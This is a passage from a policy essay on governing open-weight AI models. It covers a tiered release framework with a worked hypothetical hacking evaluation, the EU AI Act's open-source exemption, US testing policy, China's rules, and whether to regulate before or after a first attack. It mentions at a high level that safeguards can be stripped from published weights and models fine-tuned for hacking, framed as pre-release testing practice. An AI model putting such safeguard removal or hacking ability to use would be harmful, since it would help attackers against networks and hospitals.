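Tse and colleagues set the trigger lower for open weights because publication lets more people use and alter the model, in places with less oversight. Suppose 1,000 people try to misuse a model, each of whom would succeed with probability *q* if nobody intervened, and a closed model's operator blocks 95% of them. The expected number of successes is

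closed: 1,000 × 0.05 × *q* = 50*q*

open: 1,000 × *q* = 1,000*q*

The two releases would be equally dangerous only if the open model's *q* were a twentieth of the closed model's. Nobody knows the real figure for blocked attempts. Open models can also make a society more resilient by giving defenders better tools. Tse and colleagues allow for raising the thresholds over time if outside scrutiny makes open models safer.

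The developer then places the model in one of three zones. It can publish the weights of a green model, with documentation and some monitoring of the effects. It stages or restricts the release of a yellow model, and suspends the release of a red model until it has evaluated the model again.

### Applying the framework to one model

In this hypothetical example, a company wants to publish Heron, a programming model about as large as Kimi K3. The limits and test results below are invented.

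1. The company sets its limits before testing. Heron will be red if it can reliably take over a defended company network by itself. It will be at least yellow if it can often take over an undefended one.
2. To measure capability, engineers remove Heron's refusals, fine-tune it for hacking and give it the usual tools. It now takes over the undefended network in five of ten attempts and never succeeds against the defended one. The company has to use these results, even though the version it plans to publish refuses such requests. Heron is poor at biology, because the company filtered its training data.
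3. Next come the threat sources. Heron needs a machine that rents for about $24 an hour, so few amateurs will set it up themselves. But one professional team could strip its safeguards and publish the result, and any willing host could then offer that version to amateurs. The company has to plan for all of these users.
4. The environment could be a bank with careful monitoring or a server with none. Since the company can't choose who downloads Heron, it assumes there will be no monitoring.
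5. The company then considers resilience. Cloud companies can fix the flaws Heron finds within weeks, while many hospitals need a year. Closed models with the same skill came out only four months ago.
6. Heron is yellow because of its hacking ability, although its biology results alone would make it green.
7. The company gives vetted security firms access for three months, and then sells monitored access through its own service. It publishes the weights once it thinks defenders have caught up. If it trains Heron further in the meantime, it repeats the tests that the training could affect.

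A stricter trigger can bring the company to the last decision in step 7. If Heron were a closed model, the company could keep selling it with filters and monitoring and never reach that decision.

The resilience step leaves the most room for disagreement. Tse and colleagues recommend a "holistic judgment" but don't explain how to weigh hospitals that adapt slowly against cloud companies that adapt quickly. A cautious reviewer might delay Heron's release for a year, while an eager company might decide three months was enough. Waiting also helps only if defenders use the time, because a delay doesn't change who could attack with the model or the lack of monitoring once it is published.

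Another weakness is that the framework bases scrutiny on how a model's abilities compare with those of the best closed models. Models that exceed the closed frontier get the most intensive evaluation and an outside audit, while those well below it need only simplified evaluation and self-governance. Open models usually trail the frontier, so Z.ai would rarely face the strictest treatment. As closed models improve, an open model with the same dangerous abilities can also receive less scrutiny, though it is just as dangerous. And a weaker open model can help criminals with requests that a stronger closed model refuses.

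The framework is probably more practical because Z.ai helped write it, and other open developers may listen to a competitor more readily than to a critic. But Z.ai also has an interest in rules it can accept, and it would be judging its own models. Good evidence that the framework is being used would be a published zone for a named model, preferably one whose release Z.ai delayed to its own disadvantage.

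Tse and colleagues give GLM-5.3 as their example. Z.ai first let vetted security partners evaluate it in controlled settings, then widened access, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. This was an improvement on GLM-5.2, which Z.ai had published without a safety framework. But Z.ai announced the GLM-5.3 release in August, about three months before the framework came out, so the release is evidence that the company will stage a release, but not that the framework has changed a decision.

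### The European exemption and where it ends

The EU AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. Article 53 requires developers to keep technical documentation for regulators, inform the businesses that build on their models, follow copyright law and publish a summary of their training data. Developers are exempt from the first two duties if they release the model under a licence that lets people use, modify and share it freely, and publish its weights and information about its architecture and use.

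The exemption ends when a model has "systemic risk", which Article 51 presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer then has the same duties under Article 55 as the developer of a closed model. It must test the model (including with simulated attacks), reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

Epoch AI's estimate for Kimi K2.5, 5.8 × 10²⁴, is under the limit. For Kimi K3 a rough calculation is possible, because training takes about six operations per token for each weight the model uses. K3 uses 104 billion weights for each token, so it passes the limit if

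6 × 1.04 × 10¹¹ × tokens > 10²⁵

which works out at about 16 trillion tokens. K2.5's figure implies about twice that, given that it uses 32 billion weights per token, so K3 is very probably over the line.

The Act covers foreign developers that put a model on the European market, and the European Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026. The Commission can also order a developer to withdraw a model, though that wouldn't affect copies people had already downloaded. Developers don't need permission before publishing. European law comes closest to requiring testing, but developers do most of the testing themselves.

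### American policy since the summer

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI. It responds to the concern that models can find unknown software flaws and write working attacks by themselves, according to the House Republican Policy Committee's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security EO One Pager* (2026). The order directs the National Security Agency to develop a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then volunteer to give the government up to 30 days of early access, according to Lathrop GPM's *New Executive Order Signals Evolving Federal Approach to AI*. The order rules out any "mandatory governmental licensing" or preclearance, as quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*.

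The White House finished the details of its AI testing framework in August and left open models out. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), which relies on unnamed sources, reports that the framework defines a covered model as closed-source and disclaims any restriction on open models after their release. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) also reported the exemption in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*. The White House had still not published the framework in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), so outsiders can't check the wording. On 13 August, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) reported that officials were preparing to add powerful open models. No public announcement of this seems to have followed.

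By testing only closed models, officials could learn what open models will be able to do some months later, because closed models usually reach a new ability first. But they would learn little about what happens when someone fine-tunes a particular open model for hacking, and they would leave untested the only kind of model that nobody can withdraw.

The government's testing centre would also struggle to take on more work. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) found in November that the centre, CAISI (now renamed CAISSI), had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Its budget of $10 million a year is about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Two former officials said CAISSI's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office, which worries critics who want the centre's findings to be independent.

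Six companies, including Meta and Nvidia, have signed a voluntary accord with the administration. On 3 December they agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The White House statement, as CNA reports it, contains no separate terms for open models. None of the Chinese developers has signed the accord.

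In Congress, the Open-Source AI Leadership Act would promote American open models. PolicySoup's *H.R. 10152 (119th)* (2026) gives its introduction date as 27 August, and a House subcommittee passed it on 1 September. According to the sponsor's own account, Office of Rep. Gabe Evans' *Rep. Gabe Evans’ Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee* (2026), the Commerce Department would look for barriers to adopting American open models. It would also assess the risks of models from foreign adversaries, including censorship, weak safeguards and help with biological or nuclear weapons, and publish its findings.

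The sponsor's account of the bill mentions no limit on what anyone may publish and no similar risk assessment for American open models. An American model with its safeguards removed could be just as useful to a terrorist. The bill might help buyers choose a supplier, but it would do little to prevent misuse.

A broader proposal, the draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would block states from regulating AI development for three years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). California's SB 53, one of the state laws at stake, requires the largest developers to publish their safety practices whether their models are open or closed. The contents list in the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *The Great American AI Act Discussion Draft* (2026) includes a report on open-source security and support for the people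 who maintain critical software.

### China's position

China's government promotes open models. Graham Webster, a Stanford researcher quoted by The Next Web, says its AI rules aim more at political content and social stability than at catastrophic hacking or biological misuse. The main regulation, the Interim Measures of 2023, covers generative AI services offered to the public in mainland China. Providers whose services could influence public opinion have to pass a security assessment. The measures don't set a level of hacking or biological ability above which a developer must keep its weights private.

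A Chinese standards committee, TC260, has come closer to addressing which models may be released. Tse and colleagues report that, in its guidance, the committee asks developers and open-source communities to agree on shared safety rules, warn users about risks and specify prohibited uses. The committee leaves most of the details to them.

Chinese state media have also attacked the American bill. Global Times' *GT Voice* accuses Congress of double standards for promoting American open models while publicising the risks of foreign ones. That is a fair description of the bill, but the newspaper presents China's approach as purely cooperative and doesn't mention the political rules Chinese services must follow.

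### Before or after the first harm

Alexander thinks safety advocates should mostly wait. In his view, the public resents paying to prevent a disaster but reacts strongly, perhaps too strongly, after a small one. Campaigning against open weights now would use up the advocates' influence and still fail. If open models turn out to be dangerous, he expects that criminals will do billions of dollars of damage by hacking, and that governments will then ban the models long before the internet collapses.

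He makes a similar argument about biology, though he admits that biology is scarier. The median number of deaths in the non-state attacks on Wikipedia's list of bioterrorism is zero. He writes that AI will make such attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times more effective. An attack that would have killed one person might then kill two, and governments would panic and act.

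He calls one objection the strongest. Bioterrorism is so rare, and AI improves so fast, that nobody may attempt an attack between the twofold stage and the thousandfold stage. Going from 2 to 1,000 takes about nine doublings. If attempts come at random at an average rate of *r* a year and the nine doublings take *w* years, then

chance of no warning = e^(−*rw*)

| Effectiveness doubles every | Time between the two stages | No warning, with one attempt every two years | No warning, with two attempts a year |
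|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 3 years | 22% | 0.2% |
| 1 month | 9 months | 69% | 22% |

These rates are invented, and the formula assumes that investigators notice every attempt and recognise AI's part in it. Alexander answers that AI will make attacks more frequent as well as more deadly, which moves the world towards the right-hand column. He also expects hacking to alarm people first. That seems plausible, but a government frightened by hacking might write rules that cover software and not biology.

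Özcan and colleagues had argued for acting early about a year before his essay. They wrote that open weights have "no undo button", so waiting for clear evidence of harm could be a serious mistake. A ban after the first attack would stop new releases, but people would keep every model already published. If the ban took a year to pass and models' usefulness to attackers doubled every four months, developers could by then have published models eight times as useful to attackers as the one used in the first attack. With monthly doubling, the figure would be about 4,000.

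So waiting is a reasonable bet if progress is gradual and governments act quickly, and a very bad one otherwise. The response to the Hugging Face intrusion doesn't suggest they will act quickly. Alexander cites that response as an example of people reacting after a shock, but the framework the White House adopted within weeks of the intrusion was voluntary and left out open models. The attack killed nobody and came from a closed company's models, so a deadly attack with an open model might well get a stronger response.

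Acting early can do harm too. If legislators had restricted models in 2019 because of OpenAI's fears about GPT-2, researchers might have lost years of useful work on harmless models. A legislature can repeal a mistaken restriction, though it may be slow to do so. But a law written in a panic after an attack would probably be cruder than one written beforehand, and could restrict harmless models as well. Supporters of open weights therefore have their own reason to want a narrow rule early.

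A legislature could pass that rule now and have it take effect only when models reach a stated level in tests. Developers could go on publishing weaker models, and lawmakers would not have to rush to pass a law in the months after an attack. The trigger would have to be a test result rather than a disaster, since the first biological attack might come too late to serve as a warning. Lawmakers would also have to fund a testing centre that could detect when a model reached that level.
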